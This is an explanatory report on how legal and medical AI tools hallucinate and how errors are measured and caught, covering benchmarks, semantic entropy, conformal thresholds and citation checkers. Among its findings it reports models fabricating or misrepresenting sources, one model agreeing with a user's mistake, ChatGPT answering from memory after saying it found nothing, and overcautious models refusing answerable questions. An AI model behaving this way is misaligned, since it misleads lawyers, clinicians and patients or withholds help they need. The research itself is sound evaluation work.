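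People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. A fourth evaluator regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and gave the same grade 85% of the time. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool to about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI to 19%.

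Excluding refusals and other incomplete answers makes the improvement over GPT-4 look smaller. When the two Thomson Reuters tools answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could estimate what went wrong. For each tool, the table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed. A tool's percentages can add up to more than 100% because an answer can have several causes.

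| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, wrong law, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool often had good documents and misread them.

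Magesh and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose, to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, so the 17% to 33% range is not an estimate of how often lawyers get a bad answer in daily use. The comparison with GPT-4 may also favor the commercial tools, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. The answers date from March to May 2024, so they come from products that are more than two and a half years old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason.

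### Newer tests of legal research tools

Independent tests have not kept up with the products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the field changes quickly, and that each one tests particular tools on particular tasks.

The most detailed newer comparison is *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products. In July 2025, Vals AI gave ChatGPT and three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) 200 research questions written with large American law firms. Practicing lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score for accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

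ChatGPT searched the web by default, so the test compared retrieval from the open web with retrieval from legal databases, rather than answers with and without retrieval. The databases helped with sources, as the legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid authority. ChatGPT did better only on questions that needed the most recent information. Three of the four products did markedly worse on the 14 questions that covered more than one jurisdiction.

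The accuracy scores can't be compared directly with the Stanford hallucination rates, because the questions were different and Vals AI told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which made retrieval easier. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

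In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters has since evaluated its newer product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 complex tasks, with experienced attorneys reviewing the work. The company designed the benchmark itself, so the evaluation cannot replace an outside test.

Newer tests also define success more strictly, so a tool that cites only real cases could still fail them. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) has 413 expert-written questions and counts an answer as correct only if it is legally right and its cited authorities pass verification. The agents it tests can search the web and case law repeatedly for up to three hours. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers long research reports on Chinese law, grades each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report represents it faithfully and whether it applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination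 Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should also consider the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings.

### A randomized trial with law students

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested whether people produce better work with a retrieval tool, which error rates alone do not show. The participants were 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each completed six realistic assignments, such as a client email, a legal memo or an analysis of a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses retrieval) and two with o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model). The researchers assigned the tools at random.

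Both tools improved the overall quality of the work on four of the six assignments. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), citing an earlier version of the study, reports gains of 8% to 15% with Vincent AI and 10% to 28% with o1-preview. Both also made the students faster on most assignments. The students' work contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview. If every student finished every assignment, each tool was used for 254 pieces of work, so hallucinations were rare with either.

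Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to students' work compared with working without AI. This is consistent with the idea that retrieval reduces fabrication, but Vincent AI also differed from the other tool tested in supplying ready-made prompts and running on a different model. The students could correct errors before handing in their work, so the hallucination counts do not measure the tools' raw output.

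The gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The one clear gain in accuracy came from o1-preview on an assignment about a single document that the researchers had supplied, which suggests that careful reading matters as much as finding sources. Schwarcz and colleagues expected retrieval and reasoning to work better together than either would alone, and many products now combine them.

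### Whether medical sources support the claims

In medicine, Stanford researchers have measured how often a chatbot's cited sources support its statements. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes their method, SourceCheckup. SourceCheckup generates medical questions from reference texts, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into single statements and checks each statement against the sources. GPT-4 did the checking, and it agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other.

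Researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions. The four without retrieval often cited web addresses that did not exist. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but its sources did not support up to 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy.

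Support was weakest for lay questions. Sources fully supported only 30% of the answers that GPT-4 with search gave to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. An unsupported statement can still be true, so the share of unsupported statements is not the rate of false medical advice, but a patient or doctor who follows the link cannot confirm the statement there. The models tested are now several generations old.

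*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used expert evaluation to examine the retrieval process. Only 22% of passages ranked in the top 16 were relevant, and for nearly a third of the questions the search found no relevant passage. Standard retrieval made the answers less factual and less complete than those the same models gave without it, perhaps because the models treated bad passages as evidence or left out things they would otherwise have mentioned.

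The researchers then changed the system to address these weaknesses. The improved version beat standard retrieval on medical question sets for all nine models they tested. Its benefit over no retrieval varied, and was generally smaller for models that performed better on their own. The strongest models may therefore gain little from a search when answering common medical questions. Search is still useful for recent guidelines and patient records, because general training cannot supply documents that were written later or kept private.

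### Does retrieval remove the cause?

The case for retrieval as a remedy follows from the theory of Kalai and colleagues, because a citation's rarity in the training text matters much less once the citation is in the prompt. Invalid web addresses disappeared in the Stanford medical test, which supports this reasoning.

A model with retrieved documents can still generate references from memory. *Is this Citation on Point?* cites a measurement in which models invented 3% to 13% of 221,000 web addresses even with retrieval. Ordinary software can remove this cause of fabricated sources by allowing only citations to documents that the search returned.

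Retrieval does not remove the pressure to answer. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answered from memory anyway. The graders gave some of these answers partial credit, much as ordinary benchmarks reward guessing. Retrieval also does not ensure that the model understands what it reads, and it adds a new source of error because the search itself can be poor.

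Critics say retrieval replaces fabrications with misrepresented sources. Proving this would require running the same model on the same questions with and without retrieval and sorting the errors by kind. The Stanford legal test comes closest to this comparison, since Westlaw's tool appears to use GPT-4. The tool hallucinated less often than GPT-4 alone, but many of its remaining errors were incorrect descriptions of real cases. Demir counts 933 matters, out of 2,203 in Charlotin's database in October 2026, in which someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support, but the count does not separate retrieval tools from ordinary chatbots.

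Magesh and colleagues consider these errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Retrieval makes checking easier if the tool links each claim to the passage behind it, but users can still skip the check. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

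## Measuring confidence and declining to answer

If users don't check a model's answers, a product can still warn them about the answers most likely to be wrong, or withhold those answers and pass the question to a person. To do this, the product needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right and a threshold below which it does not answer. Warning and withholding don't improve the model's answers, so they prevent harm only if the estimate separates right answers from wrong ones.

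### Where confidence estimates come from

The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the model. In a pilot for his study of legal holdings, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, for an answer and its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When the correct holding was missing from the options, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in these wrong picks averaged 91%. Training for calibration can narrow the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but the improvement only partly carries over to new subjects.

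Developers can also estimate confidence from the probabilities that the model calculates for each token. If a model gives "2021" a probability of 0.5 and "2022" a probability of 0.45, the date is doubtful even though the finished sentence sounds certain. But these probabilities also reflect wording, so probability is split between "Paris" and "It's Paris" although they mean the same thing.

Another is access, because companies do not always release the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose. When Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 at the bank BNY, OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate per token. Having more candidates can help. On a set of finance and law questions, the researchers' token score rated a random wrong answer as less certain than a random right one 62% of the time with one candidate per token and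 72% with three. Guessing would achieve 50%.

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. It requires no access to the model's internals, but ten answers cost roughly ten times as much as one.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model's network computes while processing text. Researchers train the probe on questions for which they already know whether the model answers correctly. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate how much a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree, without generating those answers. Other probes predict from the question alone whether the answer will be right, so a product could decline to answer before writing anything. Only the developer or someone running an open model can use probes,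 because other people can't see the activations.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known method based on agreement comes from Oxford researchers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and sort them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. They then calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

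SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum is over all groups, and P(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c. If token probabilities are available, the researchers calculate P(c) from them. Otherwise they use the share of sampled answers in the group, which works about as well.

One of their examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutated protein. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names another protein, EGFR. The semantic entropy is

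−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | What a detector would report |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | Very uncertain |
| Six G12C, three G12D, one EGFR | 0.90 | Uncertain |
| Ten G12C (correct) | 0 | Confident |
| Ten G12D (wrong) | 0 | Confident |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, one of them biomedical. It rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning did so 69% of the time, as did a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from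 2023.

For longer texts, the researchers had a model split each text into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. The method could be used on a medical summary, but each additional claim requires more model calls.

Disagreement between answers does not always indicate an error. The method once raised a false alarm because it counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as two meanings. Legal questions pose a more serious difficulty. One question in a set used by Pawar and colleagues is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers are 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that alternates between these numbers may need the trial's location.

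### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as in the last row of the table above, semantic entropy is zero and the method misses the error. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next. They stated that it does not address errors a model has learned consistently, such as common misconceptions in its training text.

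Newer results make it hard to accept the claim in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a perspective article for clinicians, that semantic entropy is "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Pawar and colleagues found that among questions a model got wrong, all sampled answers formed a single group in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the question set. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy rated a wrong answer as less certain than a right one only 48% to 62% of the time, which is close to guessing.

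This may be partly because they grouped answers by comparing embeddings instead of testing whether the answers imply each other. Embeddings can be nearly identical for two sentences that differ in one digit. But models also repeat errors word for word. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, produced ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain.

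Combining signals helps somewhat. When all answers fell into one group, token probabilities often still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But in 21% to 56% of the wrong cases, they showed less uncertainty than for a typical right answer. A classifier that used both signals was best or tied for best in 11 of Pawar's 26 comparisons, more than any other kind of method. However, it needs labeled examples from the area where it will be used.

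Kim, Gal and colleagues examined errors that persist however the question is rephrased. After they gave the models explicit permission to answer "I don't know", seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining persistent errors, compared with 36% of the errors that rephrasing could correct. For detecting persistent errors, the models' stated confidence worked worst and their internal activations worked best. The tests used trivia questions and two fairly small open models. If the result holds more widely, hospitals and law firms that buy closed products have no access to the most useful signal for detecting persistent errors, which are the most dangerous kind.

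### What a conformal guarantee promises

Using a confidence score to decide whether to answer requires a threshold. According to *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025), methods based on repeated answers usually rely on a threshold chosen by experiment. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that calculate the threshold from cases with known answers and guarantee a limit on the error rate. They work with any confidence score, including stated confidence and semantic entropy with its sign reversed.

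Suppose a hospital wants no more than 5% of its doctors' questions to end in a wrong answer from the system. It collects 99 past questions as a calibration set, runs the model on them and has specialists mark each answer as right or wrong. Each question then gets a score, which is the model's confidence if the answer was wrong and zero if it was right. With n questions and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the score at position

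⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting up from the lowest. The brackets mean rounding up. Here this is position 95 of 99, so the threshold is the fifth-highest confidence that the model had in a wrong answer. If this was 0.83, the system answers new questions only when its confidence is above 0.83 and refers the rest to a person.

If a new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked together. The system gives a wrong answer only if the new score is above the threshold, which requires one of the top five places, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most 5%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or on whether its confidence is calibrated.

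The guarantee limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only a quarter of the questions, up to 20% of its answers can be wrong. The limit is also an average over patients. If a tenth of them are children and all the errors concern children, half of the questions about children could get a wrong answer without breaking the guarantee. The hospital can calculate a separate threshold for each group, but then it needs enough checked cases for every group. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the actual error rate depends partly on which 99 questions the hospital happens to collect.

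Another version of the method can take a fixed list of diagnoses and return a set that includes the correct one with a probability of at least 90%. When the model is unsure, the set may be too long to be useful. For longer texts, a version can delete the least certain claims until the rest meets the target.

All versions lose their guarantee when new cases differ from the calibration set. The guarantee for a threshold calculated on adults in a city hospital does not extend to a rural children's clinic. In law, a new statute can make formerly correct answers wrong while the model's confidence stays the same. Updating the model also changes how confidence relates to errors, so the hospital would have to recalibrate. It may not realize this, because finding out requires checking new answers by hand.

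Conformal methods account for repeated errors, but sometimes only by stopping the system from answering. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, the most cautious decision model in Demir's study, on 8,742 medical items. One version of Jev gave 1,819 of its decisions a probability of exactly 1, and 102 of these were wrong, which is 1.2% of all items. If a hospital used these items for calibration and wanted to limit wrong answers to 1%, the threshold would be 1, which no probability can exceed, so the system would never answer.

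### Deriving the threshold from costs

A conformal threshold starts from an error rate that somebody considers tolerable. Another way is to start from what the errors cost. Let a review by a person cost 1 and a wrong answer k, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × k, while a review costs 1. Answering is cheaper if

(1 − p) × k < 1, or p > 1 − 1/k

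If a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary review, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. If a review counts as a loss of 1, answering at 85% confidence has an expected loss of 1.5, so the system should request a review. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.5, so it should answer. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues is the same rule in different units. Their penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer corresponds to k = 4, where a wrong answer is 4 times as bad as a review.

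The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, a review prevents less harm, and the threshold for k = 10 falls to 80%.

The threshold also assumes that p is accurate. Under Jev's standard scoring, Du and colleagues found that only about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right. With k = 10, these answers have an average loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2 each, twice that of sending them all to review. Using a threshold that is correct in theory would therefore lose money or harm patients.

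The researchers got better results by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Of the answers with at least 90% confidence, 90% were then right for one version of Jev and 97% for the other. But only 19% to 25% of the items reached that confidence, compared with 40% to 42% before, and most of those items came from two of the 15 data sets, both easy for Jev. For another decision model, D3-27B, the same change lowered accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers from 98% to 92%.

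A buyer can measure such mismatches on its own cases. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe the usual measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If half of the answers have 95% confidence and 80% of those are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% are right, the error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075. In Demir's pilot, the stated confidence of GPT-6 Luna had an error of 0.29, while two decision models had errors of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items. Pesaranghader and Li recommend the measure for flagging confident errors. The measure can show that a product is overconfident in general, but not which of its answers are wrong.

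### Pairing two models on legal holdings

Demir applied the cost approach to legal citations. In his test, where some items had no correct holding, Jev picked wrong holdings less often than the text-generating models but rejected correct ones more often.

Users of a decision model can choose a different balance by setting a threshold on the probability of "none of these", whereas the text-generating models in the test returned just one answer. These probabilities were informative but far from perfect. Depending on the decision model, in 73% to 89% of comparisons, an item without a correct holding received a higher probability of "none" than an item with one. Even with an adjusted threshold, the decision models did not beat the strongest text-generating model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider, abstained as rarely as Gemini on answerable items, it recognized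 58% of the items without a correct holding, against 62% for Gemini.

The two models were more useful together. In a test on 3,720 items, Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and otherwise sent the item to a person. The percentages below are his, and the last three columns apply his cost formula, k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, to every 100 items.

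| System | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 18.4% | 3.0% | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini with pplx-decider | 9.4% | 12.7% | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |

Pairing halved the wrong citations, left the share of correct results almost unchanged at 78%, and added about 1% to the price of running the models. It is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least slightly worse than an unnecessary review. GLM 5.3 Flash paired with pplx-decider also did better than Gemini alone, with 12.8% wrong citations at about one-ninth of the price.

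Asking a second model can reveal some errors that the first model repeats when asked again, but only if the second model does not make the same error. Models sometimes share errors, as when all six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding.

Demir's figures probably understate the work for reviewers. He counted a review as work only if the correct holding was among the options, although a lawyer also spends time on the other flagged items. The correct holding was also missing from 31% of the items by design. In a practice where it is rarely missing, a second model would prevent fewer wrong citations for the same effort.

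### Medical questions with no correct option

Du and colleagues ran a similar test in medicine, replacing the correct option in 2,382 clinical questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models tested. Jev dropped from 78% to 66%, and Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, dropped from 82% to 66%. Jev failed to choose "none of the above" on about 30% of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form. All models had to answer without intermediate reasoning, so products that reason first may do better.

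Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested stronger models and let them reason. On 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the models answered 92% to 96% correctly when the right option was present. When it was missing, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked a wrong option in 6% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 11%, GPT-5.5 in 12% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18%. On a second set of exam questions, the models did so in 25% to 41% of cases. The instructions told the models that the answer might not be listed, a hint they would not normally get.

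These error rates are lower than those of older models. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 68 similar questions, each checked by a clinician. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 93% to 84% accuracy, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. The comparison is imprecise because the questions differ and Afrasyab's instructions included a hint, but models seem to have become better at noticing that an answer is missing.

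Giving models the option to abstain achieves little by itself, because a model that cannot identify its wrong answers abstains on questions it would have answered correctly. When Du and colleagues added an "abstain" option to 2,501 answerable questions, Jev chose it about 4% of the time, and its accuracy on the rest rose by at most half a percentage point. Most of the other leading models gained less than two points, and some lost accuracy.

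### When caution costs too much

A model can have a low error rate because it answers few questions. In Demir's study, the lowest share of wrong picks, 22%, came from the small model Qwen3-8B before he trained it. But the model also rejected the correct holding in 58% of the items that had one, which makes it useless for legal research. Buyers therefore need to know both how often a product is wrong and how often it declines a question it could have answered.

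Reviewers' time also limits how cautious a system can be. At k = 10, the best policy for most of Demir's pairs reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less, but it sent more than half of the items to a person, which saves a firm little time. Pawar and colleagues suggest comparing detectors at the false-alarm rate an organization can handle. When this rate rose from 5% to 15%, detectors caught many more errors on three of their question sets but hardly any more on two others.

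A patient using a chatbot alone usually has no reviewer, so if the chatbot declines, the patient gets no answer, which can also cause harm. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad as no answer, the threshold formula gives 50%, and a system set to 90% would withhold many answers that would have helped. The right threshold also varies by question. A wrong dose may be far worse than no dose, while advice to seek emergency care is usually worth giving even at low confidence.

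Asking for missing information is often better than guessing or refusing. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, then had four models judge whether the replies acknowledged the gap, for example by asking a question. According to judges from companies other than the model's own, Claude Opus 4.8 gave an overly definite reply in 8% of the conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. Some of these replies may have been reasonable, because 14 of 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab checked were still answerable. However, the judges were more lenient than two independent clinicians. In a sample of 50 replies, the judges approved 66% to 84%, while the clinicians approved 52% and 70%.

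## Checking finished text by machine

Confidence estimates often miss errors that a model repeats every time. A checker can catch some of these errors because it compares the finished text with outside sources. It also works on text from any author, so a court can use it without knowing which program wrote a brief. A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into small units, such as citations or single factual claims.
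2. For each unit, it searches for the relevant source, such as a court decision, a clinical guideline or the patient's record.
3. It compares the unit with the source.
4. It flags units that the source contradicts or does not support. Some checkers also rewrite them.

### Looking up a case and judging what it says

For legal citations, the comparison involves two tasks. The first is to check whether the cited case exists. Liu and colleagues give the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". A different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, begins on page 348 of that volume. Ordinary software can detect the mismatch and will get the same result every time.

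The second task is to decide whether the case supports the claim. In a 2025 defamation suit in Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The case is real but contains no such rule. A person or a language model has to read the decision to discover this, and either can misjudge it.

### The Princeton benchmark

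Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well models do both tasks. Of its 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were using chatbots. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are language models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

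The researchers tested the models as agents, which chose their own next step and could search the web and CourtListener. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, found 84.4% of the errors with these tools and 58.2% without them. As an agent, it averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, such as looking up a citation or searching an opinion for a phrase. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8. It found 62.8% of the errors but raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5.

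| Kind of error | How it arose | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Researchers invented the volume, report series or page | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Researchers swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Researchers changed the page number within the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | Researchers replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
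| Misrepresented source | Researchers altered the legal point, or a model misstated the holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Both agents did best on nonexistent cases, where a lookup is enough. They did worst on page numbers, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the page numbers of the printed reports. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Most of the errors are artificial, so the results may not carry over to real filings. An invented quotation in a real brief, for example, may differ from the original by much more than a synonym.

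### How many flags are correct

Recall does not show how many false alarms a checker raises. For this one needs precision, the share of flags that are correct. Liu and colleagues also report a combined score, F1, which was 55.0% for GPT-5. With P for precision and R for recall, it is defined as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.55 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.55) = 0.41

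So 41% of GPT-5's flags pointed to a real error and 59% were false alarms. For Claude Code, precision was 76%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of items that contain an error. In the benchmark, about 25% of citations (1,107 of 4,499) contain one. Errors are probably much rarer in most briefs, so a larger share of a checker's flags would be mistaken.

The researchers scored flagged passages, not citations, and one citation can involve several passages, such as a page number and a quotation. The estimate of the effect below counts each flag as one citation and assumes that the test excerpts have the same mix of errors as the whole benchmark.

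Out of 1,000 citations at the benchmark's base rate, 246 contain an error and GPT-5 finds 208 of them. At 41% precision, it also raises about 300 false alarms on the 754 correct citations, or 0.4 for each. If b is the base rate and f the number of false alarms per correct citation, then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)f)

GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its case citations in the researchers' drafting experiment. At that base rate, GPT-5's precision as a checker would be

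0.0657 × 0.844 / (0.0657 × 0.844 + 0.9343 × 0.4) = 0.13

| Share of citations with an error | Correct flags, GPT-5 | Correct flags, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 6.57% (drafts by GPT-5.1) | 13% | 41% |
| 1.23% (drafts by the best GPT-4o release) | 3% | 11% |

The two lower base rates cover only fabricated cases and mismatched names. Real drafts also contain misrepresented sources, which would raise the share of correct flags. GPT-5 found every fabricated case in the test, but even with 100% recall, its precision at the middle base rate would be only 15%. False alarms affect precision much more than missed errors do.

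### What a clerk can do with the flags

Suppose a judge's law clerk runs a checker on a brief with 100 citations, 6 or 7 of them wrong. By the same estimate, GPT-5 would raise about 43 flags, of which 5 or 6 would be correct, and miss 1 error. Claude Code would raise about 10, of which 4 would be correct, and miss 2 or 3 errors.

With GPT-5, the clerk could therefore skip more than half of the lookups and still find most of the errors, provided that the clerk keeps checking carefully when seven out of eight flags are false. Claude Code's flags take much less time to check, but the clerk would miss more errors. With either tool, a citation without a flag could still be wrong.

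A flag also does not prove that a lawyer used AI or invented anything. The agents found more than ten genuine mistakes in the original briefs, which people wrote years before ChatGPT. One brief cited volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports instead of 567.

Flags about content take the longest to clear because the clerk may have to read a long opinion. A court could therefore look up every citation automatically and reserve the clerk's reading time for these flags.

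### More citations and paid databases

The amount of checking depends on the number of citations, not on how many are wrong. If a new model halves the share of citations that are fabricated but writes twice as many citations in total, each brief contains as many fabrications as before and takes twice as long to check. Newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document, often less famous ones. Liu and colleagues also expect more filings, because AI makes drafting cheaper. When lawyers and litigants skip the check, the work falls to clerks, judges and the opposing side.

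Automatic checking can also take many steps. Half of the benchmark's excerpts contain no more than two citations, yet GPT-5 reached the limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts in the test. In 40% of them it looked up the same citation more than once, often after a search had already failed. The longest brief in the researchers' collection has more than 1,000 citations.

Limited access to court decisions also makes checking harder. American opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. About a tenth of the distinct citations in the collected briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. The test included 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, wrongly flagged 66% of them, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code 11%. The stronger agents looked for other evidence, such as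 a later decision that quoted the missing one.

CourtListener also does not show whether a decision is still good law. Paid databases fill many of these gaps, but they can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, the nonprofit CanLII provides free access to judgments from all courts, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. A Canadian tribunal could therefore assume that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

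### Checkers for clinical text

In medicine, automatic checking could save a lot of time. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, cites a model that evaluated a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for a physician.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker developed at Stanford that uses a language model to compare each statement in a summary of a hospital stay with the patient's record. In one example, a summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but the record showed that doctors had intubated him for a procedure. On model-written summaries, the checker's verdicts matched the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time.

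This figure is a poor measure of how well the checker catches errors, because most statements in those summaries were correct. If 90% of statements are supported, a program that approves everything agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time. The clinicians also disagreed about errors, with only 34% agreement on short claims in model-written summaries that at least one of three clinicians had marked as unsupported.

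The checker also treats the patient's record as true, although records contain old mistakes and copied text. It cannot detect omissions.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, measured how often a checking model's flags were correct. GPT-5.4 answered 160 heart questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, then compared each claim with European guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims flagged as false. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims flagged in the first round, and a practicing internist confirmed the genuine errors. Of these flags, 284 (47%) were correct. In 235 cases the checker was wrong, and in the other 87 the answer followed a different source or another edition of the guideline.

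One run caught 36% to 41% of the genuine errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Rewriting also introduced new errors, which made up 35% of the errors left in the final answers. Even so, the system reduced genuine errors in final answers to 1.7%, and the researchers estimate that it removed about 90% of the false content.

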